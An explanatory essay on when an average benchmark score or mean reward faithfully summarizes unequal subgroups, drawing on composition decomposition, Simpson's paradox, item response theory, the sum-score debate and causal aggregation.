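# When an average score or mean reward is a good summary of unequal subgroups

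## What an average keeps and what it discards

An average score summarizes a system's results on many tasks in one number. Machine learning uses averages both to train models and to evaluate them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a human rater gives each attempt a number called the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model to raise the mean reward over many attempts. After training, the developers run the model on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items. They publish a benchmark score, usually the percentage of items the model got right, which is an average where each right answer counts as one and each wrong answer as zero.

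Most of these averages cover parts that sit far apart. A coding benchmark mixes one-line fixes with long repairs, and a chatbot's users write in languages it handles well and in languages it barely handles. Any part whose score someone can compute separately is a subgroup. The score at which a subgroup sits at a given time is its level, and the shares that the subgroups have in the average make up the composition. With s_g for the level of subgroup g and w_g for its share (the shares add up to 1), the average is

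S = Σ w_g · s_g

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) writes a language-model benchmark's score in this way, with each subgroup's share equal to its fraction of the benchmark's items. The shares therefore often reflect only which items were easy to collect. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, draws on 12 code repositories, and those that supplied more tasks count for more. As a stress test, *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) recomputed this benchmark's results many times while randomly shifting all of a repository's tasks together, and found that such shared shifts can change the reported order of the models.

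Three subtasks with equal shares and scores of 90, 60 and 20 have a mean of 56.7. The mean keeps the total but discards the profile, which is the list of subgroup scores. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) measures this loss with a "profile gap", the average absolute difference between two models' accuracies across categories, and finds pairs of models with similar overall accuracy but quite different profiles.

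### Describing, predicting, steering

Whether the loss matters depends on what somebody wants the number for.

People use an average to describe how a model is performing. If a company wants to know what share of next month's 3,000 requests a model will handle, and the requests arrive in the same three equal parts, then 56.7% is the right answer and the differences between the parts don't matter. If the company wants to know how the model does on the hardest third, 56.7% is almost 37 points too high.

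People also use an average to explain or predict something else. When the score rises between two versions, they infer that the model "got better", or that it will do better on an untested task. For these inferences, how high each subgroup scores matters much less than whether the subgroups' scores rise and fall together.

And people steer by averages, which means choosing actions by their effect on the number. A training algorithm does this at every step, and a manager does it when picking one of two candidate models for release. Steering seems to be the most demanding use, because the action can break the very pattern that made the average informative. Parts that rose together while nobody was pushing on the mean may come apart once somebody does. (Worst-group objectives, which push on the subgroup that does worst, are one response.)

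### A working model

A simple model makes the difference between levels and movements precise:

s_g = a_g + b_g·θ + e_g

Here θ is a common factor, a single underlying quantity that the scores of several subgroups rise and fall with. The loading b_g is how much subgroup g's score changes when θ changes by one unit. The constant a_g sets the subgroup's usual level, and e_g is the remainder, which is noise or variation specific to that subgroup.

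Now average over the subgroups and compare two dates. With the shares fixed, the constants a_g cancel, and

ΔS = b̄·Δθ + Δē

where b̄ is the weighted average loading and ē the weighted average of the leftovers. So stable differences in level do no harm at all to tracking change. One subtask can sit at 90 and another at 20 for years, and if both have positive loadings and the leftovers are small, the mean rises when θ rises and so does each part.

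The mean can mislead when subgroups have loadings of opposite sign. Suppose θ is a model's readiness to refuse requests, and half of the test consists of dangerous requests it should refuse and half of harmless ones it should answer. With loadings of +1 and −1, the mean stays flat however θ changes. With +3 and −1, the mean rises by one point per unit of θ while the score on harmless requests falls by one point, so anyone relying on the mean would keep increasing θ.

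Averaging shrinks movements that are independent across subgroups, which is often the reason for taking an average. If G equally weighted subgroups have independent leftovers e_g with the same variance σ², the leftover in the mean has variance σ²/G, so averaging 25 subtasks cuts its standard deviation to a fifth. This is useful when e_g is measurement noise. But if e_g is real (the model improved at French and, for unrelated reasons, got worse at chess), the mean hides these changes. With no common factor, each subgroup's correlation with the mean is only 1/√G, or 0.2 for 25 subgroups.

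If the subtasks at 90, 60 and 20 each gain 3 points, they end at 93, 63 and 23. If instead the top one stays the same, the middle one gains 12 and the bottom one loses 3, they end at 90, 72 and 17. Both changes raise the mean by 3, from 56.7 to 59.7, but the profile gap between the two outcomes is 6 points. A common factor with equal loadings would produce the even gain. The uneven changes could come from a common factor with loadings in the proportion 0 to 4 to −1, or from three unrelated movements. Distinguishing these two explanations requires scores from many models or many dates, because a single before-and-after pair is consistent with both.

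(The gain of 12 couldn't have gone to the subtask at 90, which has only 10 points left.)

The working model ignores the fact that percentages stop at 0 and 100. In *Not-So-Average After All*, Radean and Beger simulate a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that statisticians commonly use for probabilities. The same one-unit increase in the input raised the probability by 3 points near the floor, 30 points in the middle and 1 point near the ceiling. On such a curve, a subgroup's loading depends on its level, and subgroups in the middle move the most. Item response models, the standard tools of test theory, use such a curve. So the claim that unequal levels are harmless holds for levels that are stable and well away from the ends, and it gets weaker as a subtask approaches 0 or 100.

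### When the mix changes

So far, we have treated each subgroup's share of the total as fixed. These shares often change, for example when a benchmark gets a new edition or when training prompts shift towards harder problems. The mean can then change even if every subgroup's average stays the same.

Demographers met this problem long ago with death rates, because a town with many old people has a high death rate even if it is healthy at every age. Keiding and Clayton (2014), in *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies*, trace the methods for dealing with it back to at least the eighteenth century, and give the split that Evelyn Kitagawa proposed in 1955. With 0 and 1 for the two dates, it reads

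ΔS = Σ (s_g1 − s_g0)·(w_g0 + w_g1)/2 + Σ (w_g1 − w_g0)·(s_g0 + s_g1)/2

The left-hand sum is the change in the subgroups' scores, with each weighted by the midpoint of its old and new shares. The right-hand sum is the change in the subgroups' shares, with each weighted by the midpoint of its old and new scores.

Suppose a benchmark is half easy and half hard, and a model scores 80 on the easy half and 40 on the hard half, for an average of 60. The next edition is 70% easy, and a new model scores 79 on the easy items and 34 on the hard ones, for an average of 0.7 × 79 + 0.3 × 34 = 65.5. The within-group part of the 5.5-point increase, using average shares, is −1 × 0.6 − 6 × 0.4 = −3. The composition part, using average scores, is 0.2 × 79.5 − 0.2 × 37 = +8.5. The new model is worse on both kinds of item, but its average is higher because the new edition has a larger share of easy items.

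Using the midpoints is a convention. The within-group part would be −3.5 with the old shares and −2.5 with the new ones. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, instead uses old scores in one term and new shares in the other, and shows that the same identity, the product rule for finite differences, underlies the Price equation in evolutionary biology and the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition of wage gaps in economics. Frank also stresses that the split is only descriptive. A causal reading requires a further assumption, for instance that the scores would have stayed the same if only the shares had changed. That assumption seems fair for a finished model on a new edition of a test, as long as each kind of item stays as hard as it was. It's doubtful for a model in training, since seeing more hard prompts will usually change how the model does on them.

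The set of subgroups can also change. *AI and Mathematical Work on Mastodon* (2026), a study of posts on a social network, extends Kitagawa's formula with one term for accounts that enter and one for accounts that leave. It also warns that, even under equal weighting, a new account changes the weight of every account that stays. The same is true of benchmark suites. If a fourth subtask with a level of 10 is added to the three at 90, 60 and 20, the mean drops from 56.7 to 45 with no change in the model.

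The changes in the subgroups' shares add up to zero, so the composition term vanishes when all subgroups sit at the same level, and a change in the mix affects the average only when the levels differ. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report something similar in real benchmarks. They grouped the items of 19 multiple-choice benchmarks by how similarly a model's predictions behaved on them, and for 36 models they computed HARMONY, a measure from 0 to 1 that is high when performance is spread evenly over the groups. Then they pruned overly similar items, more heavily where HARMONY was low. Accuracy stayed comparatively stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, but shifted on PubMedQA, a biomedical set, often by a statistically significant amount. The heavier pruning may itself explain part of that contrast.

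HARMONY weights each group by its size and its closeness to the mean, but closeness is relative to the groups' typical spread, so HARMONY doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. Three equal-sized groups scoring 90, 60 and 20 give a value of about 0.96, which is close to perfect evenness. A high value is therefore weak reassurance for someone who cares about the subtask at 20.

### Simpson's reversal

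The same arithmetic can give a stranger result when we compare two models. Suppose model A and model B each attempt a different set of 100 items.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 |
| Model B | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 |

B scores higher than A on both the easy and the hard items, but its overall average is 27 points lower. Kitagawa's split divides the whole gap into two parts. When each subgroup is weighted by the average of A's and B's shares, which is one half, A trails by 7.5 points within the subgroups. A's easier mix of items adds 34.5 points to its average relative to B's.

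Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, largely explain it by writing the two totals with separate lists of weights. A comparison is fair, in their terms, only if the lists are identical, and with identical lists the reversal is mathematically impossible. With different lists, a reversal also requires the model that wins every subgroup to score lower on its weakest subgroup than the other model does on its strongest. Here B's 40 is below A's 90, so a reversal is possible. If both models had scored between 85 and 95 on both the easy and the hard items, a lopsided mix could have moved the totals by a few points at most.

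When every model answers every item on a benchmark, the models' averages cover the same mix of items. In records of real use, the mix can differ between models because people may send their hard problems to the model they trust more. The mix can also differ on a test if the scorer drops items that a model failed to finish.

Using the same weights for both sides of a comparison still leaves open which weights to use. Gong and Meng treat this as a choice the investigator must make to fit the question. For the average effect of a medicine in a population, the weights are each subgroup's share of that population. For one patient, all the weight goes on that patient's type. Someone who only needs hard items solved should compare the hard-item results, 40 and 30, and ignore both totals.

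In an 1882 case recounted by Keiding and Clayton, the Danish economist Harald Westergaard counted 341 deaths among Danish doctors between 1815 and 1870. He would have expected 301 if doctors had died at the national rates for their ages, so medicine looked like an unhealthy profession. He would have expected 392 using separate rates for Copenhagen, the provincial towns and the countryside, so doctors looked rather healthy overall. Country doctors, however, died more often than expected by either calculation (74 deaths, against 53 or 60 expected).

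Whether to split a table into subgroups depends on what its numbers describe, as Edward Simpson's 1951 paper argued by labelling one table in two ways. In the first version, the numbers concern a medical treatment, recovery and the patient's sex. The treatment helps within each sex but appears useless in the pooled table, and the split table is right. In the second, a baby has played with a pack of cards and dirtied the red cards and the court cards most. Splitting the pack into clean and dirty cards creates a meaningless association between colour and being a court card, so the pooled table is right. The right table differs because sex is a possible cause of recovery, whereas dirt is an effect of the card's colour and rank. By the same reasoning, splitting a model's results by a difficulty rating fixed in advance is sound, while splitting them by the length of the model's own answers may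 create meaningless patterns.

Machine-learning papers use Simpson's name more loosely. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) applies it to metrics such as F1, which aren't plain averages over items. One model can beat another on the average of per-sample scores but lose when the same metric is computed once over the whole data set. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) looked for bias "spillover", in which training a language model to be fair on one attribute makes it less fair on others. The pooled analysis found none, but an analysis split by context found significant degradation in ambiguous contexts for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status. The paper presents this as Simpson's paradox. If the same items were used before and after training, though, the mix of contexts didn't change, and it is more likely that pooling diluted the harm with contexts that showed no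 change or that gains in other contexts cancelled it.

### Many patterns, one average effect

*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) presents sets of four graphs in which a treatment has the same average effect but different effects on individuals. In one set, the average is always 0.1. One graph shows an effect of 0.1 for everybody, and another shows effects between 0 and 0.2, so that nobody loses. In a third, effects vary widely on both sides of zero, so gains and losses partly cancel, as with a teaching method that helps most pupils and holds some back. In the fourth, the effect is zero for nearly everyone and large for a few. In another set, the effect varies with something measurable beforehand, such as how well prepared a trainee is. That set includes a "sweet spot" pattern in which only the people in the middle benefit.

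These graphs are interchangeable for describing the total, but the right action differs between them when the decision is about one person or about a new population with a different mix of subgroups.

Gelman and colleagues give good reasons for reporting averages. A randomised experiment can estimate the average effect of a drug without bias, but nobody can observe the same patient both with and without it. Estimating how an effect differs between groups can also take, under some reasonable assumptions, 16 times the sample needed to estimate the average. Model evaluators can measure individual differences more easily, because they can give two versions of a model the same test and subtract the results item by item. They don't have this advantage when the outcome is an effect on users.

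These patterns also occur in real data. *On mean decomposition for summarizing conditional distributions* (2018) compares the weight gain of obese and non-obese adolescents over five years, treating them for illustration as if they had gone through a weight-control programme. The average difference is only 1.27 kg, but the components for the bottom and the top of the distribution differ by −6.08 kg and +7.97 kg. In a model of civil war that Radean and Beger examine, doubling a country's income per head lowers the risk of war by 0.3 percentage points on average, but by 9 points for Indonesia in 1950, where the model put the risk at 53%. They also simulated a case in which the effect of one variable depends strongly on another. The average effect was +9.4 points, but 32% of the individual effects had the opposite sign. More data did not help in another of their simulations, which lacked that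 dependence. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 observations cut the share of individual effects inside the average's confidence interval from 6% to about 3%, because the interval narrowed while the individual effects stayed spread out.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on when an average can be trusted. Measurement theory gives the exact conditions under which a total score loses no information, though only data can show whether a given test meets them. Causal theory addresses whether intervening on an average has a definite effect, and optimisation theory addresses what happens to the parts when the mean is maximised. Score tables over many models can reveal a common factor, but a factor that explains differences between today's models may not explain how one model changes during training. Trend studies compare forecasts with later results. Disaggregated evaluations report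 each subgroup separately at one point in time, and comparisons of averaging rules show how much a ranking depends on the formula. Training experiments test steering most directly, because researchers raise the mean and then examine the parts, though usually for only a few models and tasks.

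## Measurement theory: when a total score loses no information

Under one well-known model of test-taking, once we know how many items a person got right, learning which ones they were adds nothing to our estimate of that person's ability, even if the items differ enormously in difficulty. The number right is then a sufficient statistic. Linacre (1992), in *Why Fuss about Statistical Sufficiency?*, quotes Ronald Fisher's 1922 definition that such a statistic should "summarize the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample".

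### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the model in 1960. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each item a difficulty δ_i. The probability that the test taker gets item i right is

P_i(θ) = exp(θ − δ_i) / (1 + exp(θ − δ_i))

The probability of a right answer is one half when ability equals difficulty, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.72 on every item. The model also assumes that, for a given ability, success on one item doesn't change the chance of success on another. In terms of the working model above, ability θ is the common factor and the item difficulties set the levels.

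Write x_i = 1 for a right answer and x_i = 0 for a wrong one. A right answer has probability P_i and a wrong one 1 − P_i, and one expression covers both:

exp(x_i(θ − δ_i)) / (1 + exp(θ − δ_i))

Because the answers are independent given θ, the likelihood of the whole list is the product of these terms:

L(θ) = exp(Σ x_i(θ − δ_i)) / Π (1 + exp(θ − δ_i))

Now split the sum in the exponent, writing r = Σ x_i for the number of right answers:

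L(θ) = [exp(rθ) / Π (1 + exp(θ − δ_i))] · [exp(−Σ x_i·δ_i)]

The left bracket contains θ and depends on the answers only through r, while the right bracket depends on which items were answered correctly but not on θ. By the Fisher–Neyman theorem, which Linacre states, a statistic is sufficient exactly when the likelihood factors in this way, so r is sufficient for θ. The derivation does not require the items to have similar difficulties.

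The best estimate of ability is the θ that maximizes L. Setting the derivative of log L to zero gives r = Σ P_i(θ), so the estimate is the ability at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number, r.

Suppose two people take a test with three items, of difficulty −2, 0 and 2. One gets the easy and middle items right, and the other gets the easy and hard items right. Both have r = 2, so their estimates solve the same equation and both equal 1.11. Their likelihoods differ by a factor of about 7.4 (exp(2)) at every θ, so both peak at the same θ.

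Linacre adapts a thought experiment to show this without algebra. An examination board has a 20-item test but decides each pass or fail on one item, drawn at random for each examinee. The next year it has only the totals. It again draws an item at random, uses the total and the item's difficulty to work out the probability that the examinee got it right, and passes the examinee with that probability. In the long run, the two procedures are equally accurate. In the three-item test, for instance, anyone with two right answers got the middle item right with probability 0.88, whatever their ability.

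The pattern of answers is still useful for checking the model. The Rasch model implies that, among people who got two of the three items right, about 87% missed the hard item, 12% the middle one and 2% the easy one. If a fifth of them had missed the easy one, we should suspect a wrong answer key or some other failure of the model. *Sufficiency* (Andrich and Marais, 2019) includes a student exercise of this kind, in which three people each get 21 of 42 items right and each get an ability estimate of −0.004. One was right on most of the easier items and wrong on most of the harder ones, while another's right answers are scattered over the whole range of difficulty. There is much less reason to believe that the model applies to the person with the scattered answers.

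### What breaks sufficiency

The Rasch model makes every item equally sensitive to ability. The two-parameter model drops this restriction by giving each item a discrimination α_i, which sets how steeply the chance of a right answer rises with ability:

P_i(θ) = exp(α_i(θ − δ_i)) / (1 + exp(α_i(θ − δ_i)))

The same derivation now gives exp(θ·Σ α_i·x_i) instead of exp(rθ). The sufficient statistic is therefore the weighted sum Σ α_i·x_i, and the plain count loses information. Suppose the three items have discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2, from easiest to hardest.

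| Items right | Number right | Estimate, Rasch model | Estimate, discriminations 0.5, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and middle | 2 | 1.11 | 1.17 |
| Easy and hard | 2 | 1.11 | 2.16 |
| Middle and hard | 2 | 1.11 | 2.70 |

So a total score loses information when items differ in discrimination, but not when they differ only in difficulty. Difficulty corresponds to levels in the working model and discrimination to loadings, although the claim here is about information in a single sitting rather than change between two dates.

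A second ability makes the total lose more information. Suppose half of the items test arithmetic, with ability θ₁, half test French, with ability θ₂, and each half follows the Rasch model. The likelihood then contains exp(r₁θ₁ + r₂θ₂), so we need both subtotals, r₁ and r₂. A total of 12 could be 10 in arithmetic and 2 in French, or 6 in each. Reweighting the items doesn't help, because a single sum generally can't recover both subtotals. But if the two abilities always differ by the same constant, so that θ₂ = θ₁ + c, the exponent becomes rθ₁ + r₂c, where r = r₁ + r₂, and the plain total is sufficient again. Whether one number is enough for a benchmark that mixes skills therefore depends partly on whether those skills rise and fall together across the models being tested.

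Linacre adds differential item functioning, which means that items of the same difficulty work differently for different test takers. For example, if a language model was trained on some of the test items, its total score would depend on which items the test included.

### Equal gains in score are not equal gains in ability

A total score can be sufficient, meaning it keeps all the information the answers give about ability, without measuring ability in equal units. The Rasch model uses the S-shaped curve described earlier, so equal steps in ability add fewer points near the ceiling. On the same three-item test, abilities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give expected scores of 50%, 65%, 79%, 89%, 95% and 98%.

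This matters whenever somebody compares gains. Suppose one model starts at ability 0 and another at 3, and both improve by one unit. The gap between their scores falls from 39 points to 30, which looks like catching up although the gap in ability hasn't changed. (The ability scale has a convention behind it too. Its units are equal in the sense that each multiplies the odds by the same factor, and someone who cares about the number of tasks completed may reasonably prefer percentages.)

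### Continuous scores

Benchmark suites usually average percentages. For such scores, test theory uses the working model from the previous section, s_g = a_g + b_g·θ + e_g. Psychometricians call the scores congeneric when the loadings b_g may all differ, and essentially tau-equivalent when all subgroups share one loading. "Tau" is the true score, meaning the score without the error e_g, so the true scores of essentially tau-equivalent subgroups differ only by constants.

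Essential tau-equivalence is the closest counterpart to the Rasch model's equal discriminations, though it doesn't quite make the mean sufficient. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with variances σ_g², the data enter the likelihood for θ only through

Σ b_g·s_g / σ_g²

The levels a_g do not affect these weights. Even with equal loadings, the best summary gives more weight to the subgroups that we measure more precisely, so the plain mean is sufficient only if the error variances are also equal. Scores that meet both conditions are called essentially parallel.

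Suppose the subtasks at 90, 60 and 20 have equal loadings but error standard deviations of 1, 1 and 3 points, perhaps because the last one has far fewer items. The plain mean still tracks θ without bias, but its error standard deviation is 1.11 points, about 60% higher than the 0.69 points for the best weighting.

### The dispute over sum scores

Psychologists disagree about how much this matters when test answers are simply added up. McNeish and Wolf (2020), in *Thinking twice about sum scores*, argue that adding up answers is a statistical model and needs the same justification as any other. They fitted two one-factor models to six ability scores for 301 people from a 1939 data set. In the parallel model, with equal loadings and equal error variances, the estimated abilities matched the sums perfectly (R² = 1.00). In the congeneric model, the standardised loadings ranged from 0.17 to 0.85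 and R² fell to 0.76, so people with the same sum could get quite different estimates. McNeish and Wolf accept sums for a classroom quiz or a first clinical interview, but think they are often too imprecise for research.

Widaman and Revelle disagreed, first in a direct reply and again in *Thinking About Sum Scores Yet Again, Maybe the Last Time* (2024). They deny that using a sum score commits a researcher to the parallel model. In their view, a plain sum is reasonable if a one-factor model of any form fits the data, and the model's exact form only determines how to compute the sum's reliability. They also stress that equal weights make results comparable between studies, because factor weights change with each new sample.

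They then reanalysed the six scores, three from verbal tests and three from speed tests. No one-factor model fitted acceptably, but a two-factor model did, with a correlation of only 0.26 between the factors. Plain sums and factor scores correlated at 0.9999 within the verbal tests and at 0.97 within the speed tests. I think this is the most informative result in the exchange because it suggests that most of the discrepancy came from adding two abilities together rather than from unequal weights. It also supports McNeish and Wolf's general advice, since anyone who had checked the factor structure first wouldn't have added up all six scores.

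Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom defended the sum score in 2024, mainly for how it orders people by ability. Suppose that items are scored right or wrong, one ability lies behind them, answers are independent given that ability, and a higher ability never lowers the chance of success on any item. Then, among people with the same total, the share with an ability above any threshold t never falls as that total rises. This property, called stochastic ordering, doesn't require items to have equal discriminations, so it holds in the two-parameter model even though the total is not a sufficient statistic there.

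The ordering by total score applies to groups, and individuals can violate it. In the three-item example with unequal discriminations, someone who gets only the hard item right has an estimate of 1.71, while someone who gets the easy and middle items right has a higher total but an estimate of 1.17. The ordering still holds for groups because such patterns are rare.

McNeish (2024), in *Practical Implications of Sum Scores Being Psychometrics' Greatest Accomplishment*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that it covers much of what researchers do. The ordering holds only approximately for graded answers such as "agree strongly", and it breaks down quickly when a test measures several abilities. He cites one review in which only 4% of studies used right-or-wrong or yes-or-no answers, and another in which only 9.5% of 1,409 factor analyses had a single dimension. Most benchmarks score answers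 as right or wrong, so the objection about graded answers matters less for them, but the objection about several abilities applies in full.

McNeish also gives examples where the loss is large. Across 25 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, plain sums agreed with the diagnosis for 73% of people, and scores from a more flexible model agreed for 93%. That model also lets the items work differently for different kinds of people, so the improvement can't be attributed to unequal weights alone. In another study, the total on a depression questionnaire explained 20% of the variance in suicidal thoughts, while the same questionnaire's items, entered separately, explained 38%. Adding predictors to a regression automatically increases the variance explained somewhat, but if most of this increase is real, the total discards a lot of information that helps predict suicidal thoughts. Stochastic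 ordering also guarantees only order, so it doesn't justify comparing the sizes of gains.

In their rejoinder, Sijtsma and colleagues agree that in many cases researchers should show that an item response model fits before using the sum. They concede that such models usually fit badly when tested seriously, though they would tolerate some misfit for practical purposes. They also defend equal weights as transparent. If examinees knew in advance which items counted most, they might change their behaviour and make the weights invalid. The same worry seems reasonable for benchmarks, since model developers could concentrate on the heavily weighted items.

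In *How Measurement Affects Causal Inference*, Gilbert (2025) compared scoring methods for estimating treatment effects, using simulations and data from 10 randomised trials. The choice of weights mattered much less than measurement error. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the scores, which error inflates. If ρ is the reliability (the share of score variance that is true variance), the standardised effect is multiplied by √ρ. With a reliability of 0.72, a true effect of 0.50 standard deviations appears as 0.42. Better weights alone don't remove this bias, because weighted scores contain error too.

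### Fluid Benchmarking

For language models, researchers can estimate the item weights from public leaderboards, which record many models' answers to the same questions. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) fitted the two-parameter model to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and HellaSwag (choosing the most plausible continuation of a text). It then held the difficulties and discriminations fixed and estimated new models' abilities from their answers.

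Their method also chooses the questions. Under the two-parameter model, the information that an item provides about ability is

I_i(θ) = α_i² · P_i(θ) · (1 − P_i(θ))

An item's information is largest, at α_i²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability. An item with a discrimination of 1 provides 0.25 there, but only about 0.05 when it is three units too easy or too hard. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the maximum. Every test starts with the same item. After each answer, the procedure re-estimates the model's ability and picks the unused item with the most information at that estimate, until it reaches a set number of items. Weak models therefore get easier items than strong ones. Raw accuracy is useless for comparing them, since the procedure keeps choosing items that each model has roughly even odds of answering correctly. The ability estimate puts results from the different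 sets of items on one scale.

Hofmann and colleagues tested this method on saved checkpoints from the training runs of six language models, with 61 to 94 per model. They compared it with both plain accuracy and ability estimates on randomly chosen items, to separate the effect of scoring from that of item selection. "Rank distance" is how far off a result on one benchmark is in predicting the model's rank on another benchmark of the same skill. "Variation" is the sum of the jumps in score between neighbouring checkpoints, relative to the overall change. "Steadiness" is the rank correlation between score and training time.

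| Measure | Items | Accuracy, random items | Ability, random items | Ability, selected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank distance (lower is better) | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Variation (lower is better) | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| Steadiness (higher is better) | 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| | 500 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 10 items, most of the improvement in rank distance comes from replacing accuracy with estimated ability. With 500 items, accuracy predicts ranks nearly as well, which fits the defenders' view that a long, equally weighted test loses little information. The smoother training curves come mainly from choosing the items. On 500 random items, ability estimates were slightly noisier than accuracy, and Hofmann and colleagues confirm an earlier criticism that item response methods with fixed sets of items can increase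 noise.

The selection also leaves out most mislabelled items, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU items contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, and a selected set contained 0.01. In the last 30% of one model's training, when it was near the top of the scale, its accuracy on 500 HellaSwag items fluctuated around the same level while its estimated ability kept rising.

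The evidence is limited because rank distance is itself measured against accuracy on another benchmark, and all the tested models were still in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. The method also depends on the models used to fit it. Items that none of the 102 models answered correctly all receive the same maximum difficulty, so a much stronger model would soon be given only questions with identical difficulty estimates. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the method regularly. They also fitted a separate ability for each benchmark, after finding that a single ability across all six gave worse results.

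## Causal theory: when an average can explain or be acted on

Sufficiency concerns what we can infer about ability from a score. To act on an average, or to claim that a higher average caused higher sales, we also need to know that raising the average by a given amount has the same effect no matter which parts increase.

Total cholesterol fails this requirement. It consists mainly of two components, LDL and HDL. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, treat LDL as raising the risk of heart disease and HDL as lowering it. A drug that adds ten units to the total could therefore raise the risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. Eberhardt, in *Causal Macro Variables*, calls total cholesterol "over-aggregated" and denies that it is a cause of heart disease, but he would accept the total if LDL and HDL had the same effect. (Many medical researchers now doubt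 that raising HDL protects anybody. The ambiguity remains as long as the two effects differ.)

Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, give a general formula for linear cases. Let the aggregate be A = Σ α_j·A_j, where A_j is part j and α_j its weight, and let β_j be the effect of one unit of part j on the outcome. An action that raises A by one unit changes each part by some amount d_j, with Σ α_j·d_j = 1. The effect of that action on the outcome is

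Σ β_j·d_j

Suppose a unit of LDL adds 2 points of risk and a unit of HDL removes 1. One more unit of total cholesterol then adds 2 points if it is all LDL, removes 1 if it is all HDL, and leaves risk unchanged if it is one-third LDL and two-thirds HDL.

The levels of the parts don't appear in this formula, so an average of subtasks at 90, 60 and 20 is no worse as a cause than an average of three subtasks at 57. The result depends on the effects β_j, which are properties of the system, and the changes d_j, which are properties of the action. The average has a single effect if the β_j are proportional to the weights, because the d_j then make no difference to it. It also has a single effect if every available action changes the parts in the same proportions. Otherwise, anyone who refers to "the effect of the average" is assuming particular d_j, usually without saying so.

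### Causal consistency

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, turned the requirement into a test for pairs of models, where one model describes the parts and the other contains only the averages. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) explains the test in words. To predict what happens when somebody sets an average to a value, we can either find a matching change to the parts, work out its consequences and average the results, or use the model of averages directly. The models are consistent if both calculations give the same distribution for every permitted intervention.

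Averages can pass. Suppose n causes X_i influence m outcomes Y_j linearly, and each cause adds the same total, a, to the outcomes, though one cause may put all of it into a single outcome while another spreads it evenly. Raising any one cause by a unit raises the mean of the causes by 1/n and the mean of the outcomes by a/m. So the two means obey

Ȳ = (a·n/m)·X̄ + noise

however we raise X̄. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use this example to show that the list of permitted interventions matters too. The example permits setting all the causes at once, but it excludes setting X₃ alone. If somebody fixes X₃ and lets the others vary, the mean still varies, and no intervention of the form "set X̄ to this value" corresponds to what they did.

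Real systems rarely pass the test. In *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024) point out that effects are usually unequal, so two ways of reaching the same total have different consequences. Rubenstein and colleagues require equal consequences only across the permitted ways of setting the average, so a modeller can pass the test by permitting very few. Beckers and Halpern also define stricter versions that require equal consequences across every possible way of setting it.

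*Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2016) instead builds the summary from the effects, putting two detailed states into the same class only if they have the same causal effect. This gives the coarsest grouping that keeps all the causal information. In the paper's test, 100 simulated neurons responded to 10,000 images containing a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both or neither. The algorithm grouped the images by the responses they produced and recovered these four classes. It also ignored a strong rhythm that half of the neurons sometimes produced regardless of the image, which a method that grouped the responses by similarity would have treated as important.

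An average groups states by their sum, but states with equal sums need not have equal effects. In the cholesterol example, grouping states by their effects would use 2·LDL − HDL instead of LDL + HDL. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) finds such weights for pairs of linear time series. For each weighted sum of the outcome series, it derives a matching weighted sum of the cause series, and an intervention on the cause series affects the outcome sum only through that matching sum. However, the weights depend on the outcome, so a weighted benchmark average that determines how many support tickets a chatbot resolves would generally have the wrong weights for predicting how many users renew their subscriptions.

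### How the choice of action creates or removes confounding

Two variables are confounded if they share a common cause that makes their correlation in past records differ from the effect of one on the other. Zhu and colleagues show that, for totals and averages, confounding depends on how someone intervenes as well as on the variables, although researchers usually treat it as a fact about the variables alone.

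In their example, two identical shops each sell two products. Suppose the products cost 10 and 2 euros, and their daily sales vary independently and by equal amounts. When a shop sells one more item than usual, that item is equally likely to be either product, so the records show an average of 6 euros of extra revenue per extra item.

The owner of shop A sets total sales to a target and keeps the mix of products that normally goes with that total. Each extra item brings in 6 euros, as in the records, and the owner concludes that nothing confounds sales and revenue. The owner of shop B waits to see how much of the expensive product sells, then adjusts the advertising for the cheap one until the total reaches the target. Each extra item brings in 2 euros instead of 6, because sales of the expensive product rise with the total in the records but not in this experiment. This owner would suspect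 a hidden common cause, but there isn't one, because revenue is price times quantity.

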